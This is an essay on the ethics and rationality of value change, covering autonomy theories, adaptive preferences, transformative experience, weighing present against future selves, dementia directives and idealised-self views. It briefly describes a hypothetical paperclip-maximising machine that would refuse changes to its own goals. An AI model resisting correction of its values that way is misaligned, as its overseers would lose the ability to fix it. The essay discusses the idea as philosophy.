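Their weakness is that they can also condemn a change for the better. Suppose Peter, a racist, starts a job alongside black colleagues and slowly comes to respect them. If he had noticed in the first week where this was leading, he would have resisted by asking for a transfer, so by Christman's conditions his respect for them is not autonomous. A defender could reply that Peter's resistance would have been irrational, but Christman requires only minimal rationality, which a racist can meet while reasoning from racist premises. If we raise the standard until Peter fails it, the verdict depends on a theory of good reasoning and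 hardly at all on the history of the change.

In a 2009 revision, Christman considers whether the person, looking back, would feel alienated from a trait because she could not accept it as part of her life story. Peter passes this test because he is glad to have changed. Elsa may pass too, if she believes the cult saved her from a life without music. Christman also requires that nothing distort the person's reflection, but then we have to decide whether the cult's teachings distort Elsa's reflection or educate her, and the cult and her parents will disagree about that.

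So the 1991 version can rule out good changes, and the 2009 version can permit indoctrination. Some philosophers instead have an idealised version of the person judge the change, but this approach has its own difficulties.

### Learning to want less

The suspicious cases so far have all involved a person or company changing someone's values. But a person's circumstances can also change her values without anyone intending it. Jon Elster's example is the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he did not want them anyway. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. He thinks it differs from learning because it is unconscious. The fox stops wanting the grapes because this relieves the discomfort of wanting what he can't have.

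Feminist philosophers have taken up this idea because oppression can have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes several of their examples. Martha Nussbaum wrote about Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women who depend on men have to put up with it. Thomas Hill imagined a Deferential Wife who moves house for her husband's career, chooses clothes and guests to suit him, and rarely forms any interests of her own. Her deference meets Frankfurt's conditions for autonomy, since she seems to have no doubts about it.

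Some philosophers conclude that a theory of autonomy must limit what people can autonomously want. On these "strong substantive" theories, a preference for servitude cannot be autonomous, however the person acquired it. This gives the answer many people want about the Deferential Wife, but it no longer judges the process separately from its result. To apply such a theory, we must already know which values are bad, and we looked at the process to avoid needing to know that.

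Others think it is too quick to treat these women as victims of their own minds. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil themselves in public. They say that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty it expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Unlike the fox, they know what they are giving up. Khader (2020) argues that a feminist account of autonomy must recognise that oppressed people absorb the norms that subordinate them but also negotiate with those norms and resist them. On her definition, a person can hold an adaptive preference autonomously. Marilyn Friedman similarly allows that a woman who stays with an abusive husband may have thought critically about her options and rejected the others. Andrea Westlund thinks a woman can be authentically committed to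 norms that subordinate her, but that to be autonomous she must also be answerable for that commitment when others challenge it.

Westlund's condition is useful beyond this debate, because many methods of indoctrination work by keeping challengers away. A cult member who has learned good answers to every challenge would still meet the condition, though one who can only repeat slogans or leave the room would not.

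Elster's description, on the other hand, covers too much. Suppose a climber loses the use of his legs. For a year he longs to climb again, and then, without deciding to, he stops caring about climbing and spends his evenings playing chess. He has adapted unconsciously to fewer options, just as the fox did, but most people would be happy for him. The difference between him and Vasanti is probably mostly in their circumstances rather than their minds. No one can give the climber back the use of his legs, but Vasanti's husband could stop beating her, and he benefits from her belief that nothing can be done. If so, it makes more sense to object to the beating, and to her having nowhere else to live, than to her adaptation, and to improve her options before telling her what she really wants.

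### Aspiration

All these tests are designed to catch bad changes, whereas Agnes Callard's work on aspiration is about how a change of values can go well. How Daniel could have had a reason to learn to love jazz is puzzling. He didn't enjoy it, so he wasn't acting on a love of jazz. If he had only wanted to please his friend, he would have been acting on a value he already had, and he could have stopped as soon as she was pleased. Callard thinks he acted on a proleptic reason, one based on a value he could so far grasp only in part. He had an inkling that jazz was worth loving, and he went to the next concert to find out what he was missing.

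If Callard is right, someone can pursue a new value rationally without deriving it from the old ones. Her account also gives self-determination a clear meaning, since the aspirant does much of the work of changing himself. It is less help to an aspirant who wants to know whether the value he is pursuing is a good one. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting with the same kind of inkling, a sense that these people had found something she lacked. She could not tell from the inside whether there was anything good behind it. Aspirants are also easy to exploit, because a beginner has to trust teachers whose judgement she can't yet check. Daniel's protection comes mostly from his circumstances, since he has other friends, other sources of music and nobody who will punish him for stopping.

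Besides, people do not aspire to most of the changes in their lives. Peter, for example, never set out to respect his colleagues. A person can usually aspire to a value only if she already partly grasps it, and some of the most important changes, including those known as transformative experiences, bring values she did not anticipate.

### How hard must an experience hit?

The commitment-based theory of preference change is a formal model in which an experience must pass a threshold before it changes what someone wants. The threshold is meant to prevent fickleness, since nobody would finish a degree if a paper cut could make them reconsider their choice of subject.

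Doyle and Paris are medical students who prefer medicine to physics by the same amount. They watch a patient die, and the death affects them equally. They learn nothing new about either subject, since they already knew that patients die and roughly how it would feel. Yet Doyle comes to prefer physics and switches to it, while Paris stays in medicine. To explain this, the model gives every preference a degree of commitment, which is how hard the preference is to dislodge. Commitment is different from strength. A lover may want someone desperately and forget her within days, while most people only slightly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, but would need something like a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

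An experience has two parts in the model: the new preference it suggests and its intensity. The preference changes only if

intensity > sum of the commitments to all the preferences the person would have to give up

The patient's death pushes them toward preferring physics with an intensity of 7. Doyle switches because his commitment to preferring medicine is 6, but Paris does not because hers is 8. If there is more than one way to accommodate the new preference, the person takes the one where the violated commitments add up to the smallest total.

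The total matters because preferences depend on one another. Suppose Doyle also ranks biology between medicine and physics. If he only swapped medicine and physics, his preferences would be circular, since he would prefer medicine to biology, biology to physics and physics to medicine. He also has to give up one of his preferences about biology. Suppose his commitment to medicine over biology is 3 and to biology over physics is 2. The smallest consistent change moves physics to the top and leaves medicine above biology, which overrides commitments totalling 6 + 2 = 8. The same death, at 7, is no longer enough, so he stays in medicine. This seems true to life, since people find it harder to give up a value when many of their other values depend on it.

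The model's proponents mean it partly as a description of how people change and partly as a standard of rationality. They argue that limiting change saves mental effort, protects preferences that people worked hard to form and lets them carry out long plans. As a standard, though, the threshold is not enough, because a cult can also supply intense experiences. The proponents suggest that we could roughly measure intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. A weekend of drugs, constant chanting and no sleep might easily score 9, which would overturn both Doyle's 6 and Paris's 8. Torture would score even higher. The proponents also suggest that social pressure may affect how committed people are, so a cult could work more slowly, first wearing Paris's commitment down from 8 to 5. An experience of 7 would then be enough.

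A threshold of this kind can also exclude good influences. Twenty quiet conversations with a wise tutor, each scoring 1, would never change Paris's mind, because the model compares each experience separately with her commitments. Yet together they would probably be a better reason to change course than one terrible afternoon. The model is more plausible as an explanation of why the same event changes one person but not another. Even then, researchers would have to measure an experience's intensity independently of whether it changed anyone, which the model's proponents admit would be difficult.

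### Parents, converts and a slaughterhouse film

The tests are more interesting when we apply them to ordinary cases, since hardly anyone defends cults. Tom's parents raise him to be kind, using praise, scolding and their own example, before he is old enough to question them. Ruth is suddenly convinced at a funeral that she has lived selfishly, and she joins a church and leaves her career to run a shelter. Anna has always known that animals suffer, but she starts to care only after a campaigner shows her a film shot inside a slaughterhouse.

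| Test | Tom's upbringing | Ruth's conversion | Anna and the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: wholehearted approval | Passes once he is old enough to approve | Passes | Passes if she is glad to care |
| Christman (1991): no resistance on reflection | No clear answer | Fails if she would have stayed away | Fails if she would have refused to watch |
| Mele: nobody reversed the person's character | Passes, as he had no character to reverse | Passes | Passes |
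| Ammann: self-determined, with a chance to correct course | Fails at first | Fails at the funeral, may pass later | Passes in part |
| Commitment model: intensity above commitments | Passes easily, as he has few | Passes | Passes |

Elster's and Callard's ideas fit only some of these changes. Tom may learn to want only what his family can afford, much as Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes it couldn't reach. Ruth would be an aspirant in Callard's sense if she had been searching for a better way to live for years, but not if the funeral took her by surprise.

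None of the tests gives a reason to object to Daniel's change. Christman, Mele and Ammann would all object to what happened to Sally and Elsa, for similar reasons. Other people bypassed or disabled the judgement that the two women would have used to resist. Frankfurt's test and the commitment model don't capture this because they leave out where the change came from. The main disagreements are about changes like Ruth's, which nobody planned and the person did not control.

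Such changes may be fairly typical of moral conversion. Liberti, in *On Radical Moral Change*, draws on Kristján Kristjánsson's description of "epiphanic" moral conversions as abrupt, emotional and usually unplanned. Liberti herself picks out changes in core values that people receive passively and experience as sudden. If self-determination were required at every moment, all of these would be illegitimate. Kristjánsson avoids this conclusion by counting a change as a moral conversion only if it is an improvement, but that definition can't help Ruth find out whether her change is an improvement.

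Looking at the following year is more promising. Ruth had no control over what she felt at the funeral, but afterwards she may have read the church's critics, argued with her old friends and spent a month away to see whether the conviction lasted. Or the church may have told her to drop her friends and sell her flat within a week. The funeral is the same in both cases, but only in the second has someone taken away her chance to reconsider, and the church would have had little reason to do that if it expected her to stay anyway.

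Anna's film raises a problem that none of the tests fully covers. It taught her almost nothing, so its effect came from shock. That may be acceptable, because people can know a fact for years without taking it in, and a vivid picture may give it the attention it always deserved. But a film about a brutal crime by an immigrant can produce a hatred of immigrants by the same means, and the viewer may approve of his hatred as much as Anna approves of her concern. If we accept one change and reject the other only because we like animals and dislike prejudice, we are no longer judging the process.

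Accuracy may be one relevant difference. If the slaughterhouse in the film is typical, the film has made Anna feel the importance of something true. If the campaigner searched for the cruellest one in the country and presented it as normal, he has deceived her, even if the footage is real. The film about the crime is deceptive if it leads viewers to think most immigrants are violent. Ammann's criterion concerns who is in control, and Christman's rules out self-deception, but a test of legitimate change should also rule out deception by others. Anna also needs time to get over the shock. It is a bad sign if a campaigner demands a donation or a pledge while she is still crying, and a better sign if he gives her something to read and she still cares three weeks later.

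### Nobody chooses their first values

Tom is the hardest case because, at two years old, he has no values to guide a choice. His parents decide what he will care about and instil it through rewards, repetition and his complete dependence on them, which are also among the cult's main methods. If every acceptable change had to be self-determined, no upbringing would be acceptable, and neither would anything that people later chose because of their upbringing.

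Christman's hypothetical question has no clear answer for a toddler. We could imagine one able to reflect on how his parents are shaping him, but we would have to invent the values he judged them by. Mele avoids the problem by looking for a reversal of values, and a toddler has none yet to reverse. This seems too lenient as a test of upbringing, since parents who raised a child from birth to hate his neighbours would not have reversed anything either. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* argues that Mele's historical requirement for adults should be paired with a theory for toddlers and other beginners that does not depend on their history.

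Such a theory could judge an upbringing by what the child can do later. Many feminist philosophers hold that people become autonomous through their relationships with parents, teachers and friends. A child whose parents say nothing about values is no freer, because he will pick up values from someone else or lack the habits of attention and self-control he needs for reflection. We can compare Tom with a boy whose parents keep him away from other children, teach him that doubt is a sin and threaten never to speak to him again if he leaves the faith. Neither boy chose his first values, but at twenty Tom is much better able to revise his.

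Even this standard is not neutral. Tom will use the values his parents gave him when he revises them, and a child who learned to enjoy questions will revise more than one who learned to prize loyalty. A community that considers obedience the highest virtue will object that the standard favours people who like changing their minds, and to some extent it does. Ammann's defence is that anyone who wants to be free to develop her own values should want the same freedom for others. That is a good argument for people who want this freedom, but it may not persuade someone who values obedience. Process tests let us postpone many disagreements about what is right, but they still rest on at least one value, the freedom to develop one's own values.

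The nobleman's wife can still use them. If his relatives wore him down with flattery and threats, she has a reason to distrust his request that she revoke the document. But that doesn't mean she should go back to what he wanted at 25. He may have become a socialist because a charismatic tutor frightened and dazzled him at sixteen, in which case he acquired his old ideals no more legitimately than his new ones. An illegitimate change doesn't show that the earlier values were the person's real ones, since those had influences too, and his first values came from people he did not choose.

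## How should a person weigh the values they have against those they will come to have?

Parfit's young nobleman expects his values to change, but he plans using only the values he has at 25. He could instead plan for his older self, who will have to live with the result. Anyone thinking of having a child, emigrating or joining the army faces the same choice, because people often want different things afterwards.

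### Gandhi and the slaveholder

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to be murdered and expects that he would kill people if he took it. The entry *preference stability* on the website LessWrong applies the same reasoning to an imagined machine that cares only about producing paperclips. By default, the machine would not change itself to stop wanting paperclips, because it would then produce fewer of them.

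The choice is easy if Gandhi judges it by his present values, and it makes no difference that he would be happy with his new desires once he had them.

Suppose someone offers a slaveholder in South Carolina in the 1820s a pill that will make him an abolitionist. He thinks slavery is right and that abolition would ruin his family and his state. He expects that after taking it he would free the people he enslaves and campaign for his neighbours to do the same. By his present values this would be a disaster, so he refuses too.

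The slaveholder's reasoning matches Gandhi's at every step, and the two men differ only in what they care about. The argument takes values as given, so it works equally well for a pacifist, a slaveholder and a paperclip machine. If Gandhi is right to refuse to change his values and the slaveholder is wrong to refuse, the reason must be that murder and slavery are wrong, since both men would be giving up their values.

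Ordinary experience can change a person's values as the imaginary pill does, but more slowly. Slate Star Codex's *Don’t Be An Asch-Hole* (2014) imagines bringing Southerners from the early 1800s to the present and letting them live for a few years in a society where almost everyone thinks slavery is wrong. They would probably give up their support for slavery without learning many new facts. A slaveholder who could foresee this would have the same reason to refuse the trip as he had to refuse the pill.

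### When present values favour a change

Someone who decides by her present values can still accept some changes to them. People with hay fever happily take a drug that stops them caring about pollen, because they only ever cared about it as a cause of sneezing. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* compares this drug with a pill that would end Gandhi's pacifism, and asks whether our willingness to stop caring about something is a good guide to whether it matters morally. It seems to be a poor guide, since a slaveholder may be as unwilling to give up his belief in slavery as Gandhi is to give up his pacifism.

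A person may also have other values that outweigh the one at risk. In a discussion of erratio's *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (2010), a reader called Alicorn describes Charlie, who is depressed but reluctant to take a pill because he values not being deluded. Alicorn points out that Charlie might still take it if he also cares about his family, who suffer from his depression.

Some slaveholders had values of this kind. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes Brisbane, a preacher in Beaufort County who thought slavery was justified by necessity but refused to defend it as right in itself. His neighbours stopped attending his sermons, and he was at one point jailed and threatened with tarring and feathering. He still accepted the argument from necessity, but he worried that he had not examined the whole case against slavery. Abolitionist writing was hard to find,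 because Southern post offices refused to deliver it and travellers who carried it risked lynching. Brisbane might well have refused a pill that made him an abolitionist overnight. But he wanted to consider the matter properly, which gave him a reason to look for books that might change his mind.

Perhaps, then, the slaveholder should accept a pill that only improved his reasoning. Schaefer's *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* distinguishes direct enhancement, which gives people a particular moral belief or motive, from indirect enhancement, which makes them more reliable at reaching correct moral views without specifying which ones. Schaefer is wary of direct enhancement partly because he thinks moral disagreement is valuable. A slaveholder who is sure of his views should expect better reasoning to confirm them, so he can take the pill with a clear conscience.

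Ten of his neighbours might take the pill first and all become abolitionists. If he cares only about preserving slavery, he will now refuse to take it. If he also cares about being right, he should treat their change of mind as evidence that he is wrong, provided he has good grounds for thinking that the pill improves reasoning. He will have to check those grounds with his current reasoning, but that is easier than deciding in advance whether slavery is wrong.

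### A hundred small pills

Gandhi's choice is harder if the change comes in small steps. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines offering him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. After he takes the pill, he gets the same offer again.

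Suppose Gandhi is offered $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill lowers his reluctance to murder by one percentage point. He decides that he can safely go down to 95%, so he plans to take five pills and stop. But after the fifth pill he cares a little less about pacifism, and 90% now seems a reasonable place to stop. At 90% he thinks the same about 85%. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing another five points, he will take all hundred pills and end up with $100 million and no objection to murder, which the original Gandhi would never have agreed to.

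Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. The number five is somewhat arbitrary, but once he has committed to it, it becomes what Alexander calls a Schelling point, a dividing line with special importance. Gandhi has to commit before he takes the first pill, because at 95% he will be just as keen to set the limit at 90%.

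Decision theorists have studied similar plans for resisting temptation. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who would like to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. If he takes his later choices into account, he will not log on. Similarly, Gandhi could predict that one pill will lead to a hundred and refuse the first. This "sophisticated choice" preserves his pacifism, but he gives up the $5 million he could safely have had. The friend's threat is a form of "binding", which removes or penalises the later option. A third approach, "resolute choice", is to make the best plan by one's present preferences and then stick to it. Pettigrew objects that someone who did this with a plan for his whole life could never form new preferences and act on them.

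The same objection applies to binding oneself if the later values are better. If the slaveholder were offered $1 million for each pill that made him 1% less attached to slavery, he too could take five and ask a friend to make sure he never takes a sixth. Peter could have protected his prejudice by resolving at the start to leave as soon as he noticed he was enjoying his black colleagues' company. A fixed line is useful to someone who already has good reason to trust his present values more than his later ones, but drawing the line gives him no new reason to trust his present values.

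Pettigrew suggests that people find it easy to side with the earlier self in cases of temptation because the later preference is short-lived. Someone who wants to spend only five minutes online may prefer thirty once he has started, but soon after logging off he again wishes he had spent only five. Becoming a parent is different because the new values usually last, so the person doesn't return to his earlier view.

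### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

Gandhi knows exactly what his pill will do, but most people facing a profound change do not. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that they therefore cannot choose rationally in the usual way. She defines a transformative experience as one that teaches people something they could not have known without having it and also changes their core preferences. Her main example is having a first child.

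Suppose Maya has no children and is deciding whether to have one. Decision theory requires her to assign a utility to each outcome, which Paul takes to mean estimating how valuable it would be to live through it. People normally do this by imagining themselves in the situation. Paul thinks Maya can't reliably imagine being a parent because she has never felt what a parent feels for a child. Her preferences will probably also change in ways she can't foresee. She therefore can't assign a reliable utility to motherhood, which she needs to calculate whether having a child has the higher expected utility.

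Paul's solution is for Maya to ask whether she wants to find out what being a mother is like, since she can't know whether she would enjoy it. Paul calls the value of finding out "revelatory value". Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit with a notorious smell, can reasonably try it because she wants to discover what it tastes like. Similarly, Maya can choose motherhood because she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become, or decline because she is content not to know.

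Curiosity seems a weak basis for some of these choices. Gandhi would also discover something by taking the murder pill, and so would anyone who joined a death squad. Paul could reply that moral reasons settle those cases, since she sets moral values aside to concentrate on personal choices. But even in personal choices, almost every option offers some discovery. Maya would learn what motherhood is like if she had a child, and what growing old without children is like if she didn't. Paul also wants people to make such choices authentically, which for her involves imagining the outcomes. Critics have pointed out that this fits badly with her solution, which is meant for people who can't imagine them.

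Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that Maya can know how good an experience would be without knowing what it feels like. Most people have never had a kidney stone, but they know from those who have that they should avoid one. Maya could likewise ask parents who were like her before they had children. Paul answers that statistics about other people are too coarse to predict how Maya will respond.

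The statistics are hard to interpret. Geißler and Laude reported in 2016 that only about a fifth of parents regret becoming parents. But Luhmann and colleagues found in 2012 that parents' life satisfaction falls on average after a birth and stays below its earlier level for several years. Maya would need to decide which finding matters more to her. The low rate of regret is also partly a result of the change she is trying to assess, because parents who love their children will rarely wish they had not had them.

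Mathony and Messerli compared studies of how well people forecast their own happiness and found that people made errors at about the same rate whether or not the event was transformative. If that is right, Maya is no worse at predicting her happiness than someone choosing a holiday. But people often predict their happiness poorly in ordinary cases too, and someone can correctly predict how happy she will be without foreseeing what she will care about.

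Maya may not need to know what motherhood is like if her other reasons are strong enough. Reuter and Messerli propose that people give each consideration a weight and score the options on it. In one example, the partner's wishes have a weight of 0.40, money 0.35 and the unknown experience 0.25. If her partner wants a child (1 for, 0 against) and money is neutral (0.5 each way), the known considerations give

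having a child: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575

not having a child: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, that would only raise the second total by 0.25, to 0.425, so having a child would still have the higher total. Reuter and Messerli asked people how much weight they gave to the experience, and it was often low enough for them to choose this way. Chituc, Paul and Crockett reply that people may play down whatever they find hard to evaluate. If motherhood changed Maya's weights as well as her tastes, she would also have to decide which set of weights to use.

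### Averaging over one's selves

To resolve conflicts between present and future values, Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves who exist at different times and may want different things. The present self makes the decision, but on behalf of the whole group, much as a voter may take other people's interests into account. It should therefore use an average of the selves' utilities, weighted by how much each self should count.

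One of his examples is someone who values independence and dislikes conformity but is thinking of joining the police. She knows that recruits nearly always adopt the values of their colleagues and become more conformist. Give her some invented scores on a common scale. Not joining scores 7 for her present self and 7 for her future self, because her values would stay the same. Joining scores 2 for her present self and 9 for the officer she would become. If *w* is the weight of the present self, and the future self has the rest, then

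joining = 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

not joining = 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7

Joining scores higher than staying out only if 9 − 7*w* is greater than 7, so *w* must be below 2/7, or about 0.29. If both selves count equally, joining scores 5.5 and she should stay out. If the present self has a weight of 0.2, joining scores 7.6 and she should apply. Someone who decides only by present values, as the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs recommends, sets *w* at 1 and always gets Gandhi's answer. Someone who chooses whatever she will later be gladdest to have done sets *w* at 0.

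Pettigrew can also include uncertainty about the future self's values. Suppose the recruit talks to serving officers and concludes that she has a 70% chance of coming to score joining at 9 and a 30% chance of hating the job and scoring it at 1. The expected score for her future self is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6. Both selves now score joining below 7, so she should not join, whatever the weights.

But the weights usually do matter, and Pettigrew does not claim to fix them exactly. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, he argues that people owe something to their future selves, who have to live with the decision, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for them. These duties rule out some weights, such as giving the future self none, but leave many others open. In his 2019 book he also suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected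 to the present one and share more of its values. This is appealing because few of us want to spend our lives serving a future self we would despise. But it gives the least weight to the future selves who disagree most with the present one, so the abolitionist a slaveholder might become would have hardly any influence on his decision.

The method also makes the strong assumption that the two selves' utilities share a common scale. A person's choices reveal how strong her preferences are relative to one another, but not how strong they are in absolute terms. If we multiplied all the officer's utilities by ten, she would make the same choices, but joining would score 90 for her, and the method would favour joining whenever *w* was below about 0.94. Isaacs raises this as an objection to averaging across different sets of utilities. Comparing two selves may be easier than comparing two strangers,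 because the officer can remember wanting independence. But she may remember it badly, especially now that she thinks independence is overrated.

Even with a perfect common scale, it is unclear whether every future self's values should count. Suppose refusing the murder pill scores 10 for both the pacifist Gandhi is now and the murderer he would become, and taking it scores −100 for the pacifist. With equal weights, taking the pill wins if the murderer would score it above 120. This implies that Gandhi ought to take the pill if it would make him love killing enough, which can't be right. A murderer's enthusiasm for murder should not count in its favour, and greater enthusiasm makes matters worse.

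We could refuse to count selves with immoral values, but the slaveholder would then exclude his abolitionist self, whom he considers immoral. Or we could exclude only selves created by unacceptable means. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child he doesn't want. He comes to love the child so much that when he learns what the government did, he says he is glad. Excluding selves created this way would stop officials from using his later approval to justify the manipulation, and we wouldn't first have to decide whether parenthood is good. But this rule wouldn't exclude Gandhi's later self if he took the pill freely and knew what it did, so a moral limit on which selves count seems unavoidable. Averaging is more useful when neither set of values is corrupt, as when someone is deciding whether to emigrate or have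 a child.

### A right to stay as one is

The man whom the government pushed into adopting a child has a complaint even if they are both better off. Silver (2026) argues in *Don't Tell Me to Change* that people have a moral right not to undergo transformative experiences. He calls this self-affirmative autonomy and adds it to a right that Farbod Akhlaghi had already defended, the right to choose such experiences for oneself and discover who one will become.

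Silver gives the example of Samuel, a strong seventeen-year-old student with enough credits to start university a year early. Silver thinks it would wrong Samuel to force him to skip his last year of school, even if his parents are right that he would be happier, because university would transform him and he is entitled to finish school as the person he is. Silver thinks it would be wrong to force such a change even on a young adult who had no plans for the year.

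Silver bases the right to stay the same on self-authorship, the part people play in making themselves who they are. He thinks that without it a person would only be moved by urges and would not have values of her own. The right therefore doesn't depend on whether those values are good. But Silver allows that people can forfeit it by violating the rights of others, as criminals and bullies do. By the same reasoning, a slaveholder has no right to remain as he is, since he violates the rights of others every day. Losing that right does not make every method of changing him acceptable, so whether someone may secretly give him a pill that changes his values is a separate question.

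The right to remain oneself is harder to apply when morality seems to require transformation. Silver imagines a version of *The Terminator* in which a man from the future tells Sarah Connor that she must become pregnant because her son will be essential to humanity's survival. He thinks there is a case that she ought to have the child, but that demanding it would still wrong her. Some moral theories also imply that people should choose their careers to do the most good, or give away so much money that they would have to live quite differently. People usually consider such demands excessive because they require too much sacrifice. Silver's objection would hold even if the person ended up better off, because she would still have to give up her right to remain herself.

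Silver goes further and suggests that people may owe it to themselves, as a matter of self-respect, to affirm who they are. Someone who transformed herself because morality required it might then do the right thing and still wrong herself. This part of the argument is weaker. If Sarah decides, after careful thought, to become a different kind of person for the sake of others, it is hard to see whom she has wronged. She made the decision herself, so it is as much an act of self-authorship as refusing would have been. Silver accepts that people may often choose transformation. He thinks it is capricious change that shows a lack of self-respect, and Sarah's decision would hardly be capricious.

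Critics can also say that many comfortable people have forfeited the right because they benefit from injustice to the global poor. Silver accepts that his argument may fail if this is true. In any case, such a right mainly limits what other people may do. It explains why nobody should put the murder pill in Gandhi's tea, but not why he should refuse it if offered it openly.

### Advance directives in dementia

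People who write an advance directive in case they develop dementia are trying to settle a conflict between their present and future values before it happens.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real patient called Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student who visited her regularly described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She liked music, painting and peanut-butter sandwiches. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Now suppose she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

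Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. A woman may have a critical interest in not ending her life in a state she considers degrading, and Dworkin thinks she keeps that interest after she can no longer think about it. If Margo were still competent, she could change her mind and tear up the document. But he believes she can no longer judge her life as a whole, so her contentment doesn't count as a change of mind.

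Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that the doctors should give much more weight to Margo as she is now. Margo enjoys her days and has an interest in having more of them. When she signed the document, she had never had dementia and may have imagined it as far more miserable than it turned out to be. This is close to Paul's point about parenthood, except that Margo can't revise her decision in light of what she has learned. Dresser also doubts that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposes. And if Parfit is right about identity, the connections between the earlier and later Margo may be too weak to give the earlier one authority over the later one's death.

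Dworkin's strongest point is that we often respect people's wishes about things they will never experience, such as what happens to their children after they die. But dead people have no competing interests, whereas Margo would lose something she enjoys. His view is easier to accept when the patient is in constant distress or barely conscious than when she is happily painting.

Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that Dworkin and Dresser both overlook what many patients can still do. Dworkin assumes that someone who has lost her grasp of her life as a whole can no longer have critical interests. Jaworska replies that a patient can have them as long as she can still value things. Valuing something is more than wanting it, because a person who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-respect may depend on it. One Alzheimer's patient, Dr B, took pride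 in helping a psychologist with his research and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. He could no longer have organised a research project, but he still had views about what was worth doing. Jaworska thinks carers should take such values seriously and supply the planning that the patient can't manage. For patients who no longer value anything in this sense, the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser remains.

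Her distinction affects everyday care as well as decisions about life and death. Suppose Anna is 85 and has been a vegetarian for half a century. She has dementia, lives in a nursing home and keeps asking for the sausages that other residents are eating. Dworkin's view favours refusing her request, while Dresser's favours granting it. Jaworska would ask whether Anna still values animals. If Anna gets upset whenever she sees an animal in pain, she probably still values them and may only have forgotten what sausages are made of.

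## Can an idealised version of a person decide which changes are right?

Anna at 35 would have refused the sausages that Anna at 85 keeps asking for. Many philosophers would leave the decision to her idealised self, the person she would be with more information, better reasoning and more time to reflect, rather than to Anna at either age. On this view, a change in her values is good if her idealised self would approve of it, and something has gone wrong if that self would be horrified. The idea is attractive because it allows people to be mistaken about what matters without appealing to any authority but themselves.

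### The ideal adviser

The idea is plausible because some desires rest on factual mistakes. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes wanting to drink from a glass until one learns that it contains poison, and wanting to see a man hanged until one learns that he is the defence lawyer and not the accused. In both cases the better-informed desire seems better. But a fully informed person also has different needs. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), crazy88 and a co-author point out that someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, although a version of her who knew everything would not want to, because she would already know. So the usual question is what the informed self would advise the actual person to want.

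Peter Railton's version, from 1986, is probably the best known. He imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk to settle his stomach. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. His idealised version, "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and reasons without error, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton idealises the person's information and choice of means to ends, but leaves their constitution and circumstances unchanged. He offered this as an account of what is good for someone. He thought moral rightness depends instead on what would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally.

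In 1989 David Lewis argued that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants a drug but does not want to want it, does not value the drug. Lewis's account leaves people's dispositions as they are, and he accepted that these might differ from one person to another.

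In 1994 Michael Smith proposed a more demanding standard. His fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she has revised her desires until they form a coherent and unified set. She advises her actual self, taking that self's circumstances and weaknesses as they are. A man who has just lost badly at squash should ideally shake his opponent's hand, but if he is so angry that he would hit his opponent, his rational self would advise him to leave the court. Smith also thought that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given situation. He accepted that if they would not, there are no moral reasons of the kind we think we have.

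### Balancing principles against cases

John Rawls described a process that people can attempt themselves. They start with their considered judgements, those they make calmly and confidently with nothing to gain, such as the judgement that slavery is unjust. They then look for principles that would explain these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until their principles and judgements all fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In the "wide" version, they also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them. The process idealises the fit among people's beliefs. It fixes only their starting point, since they can give up any single judgement along the way.

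Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives an example of a conflict the process must resolve. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is acceptable to buy such a suit when the money could save a child far away, and he sees no moral difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these three views. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would drop the claim that there is no difference, but someone else might stop buying suits instead.

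### Extrapolating everyone at once

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He asked what goal programmers should give an AI powerful enough to decide the future, and he didn't trust any programmer, including himself, to write down the right morality. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

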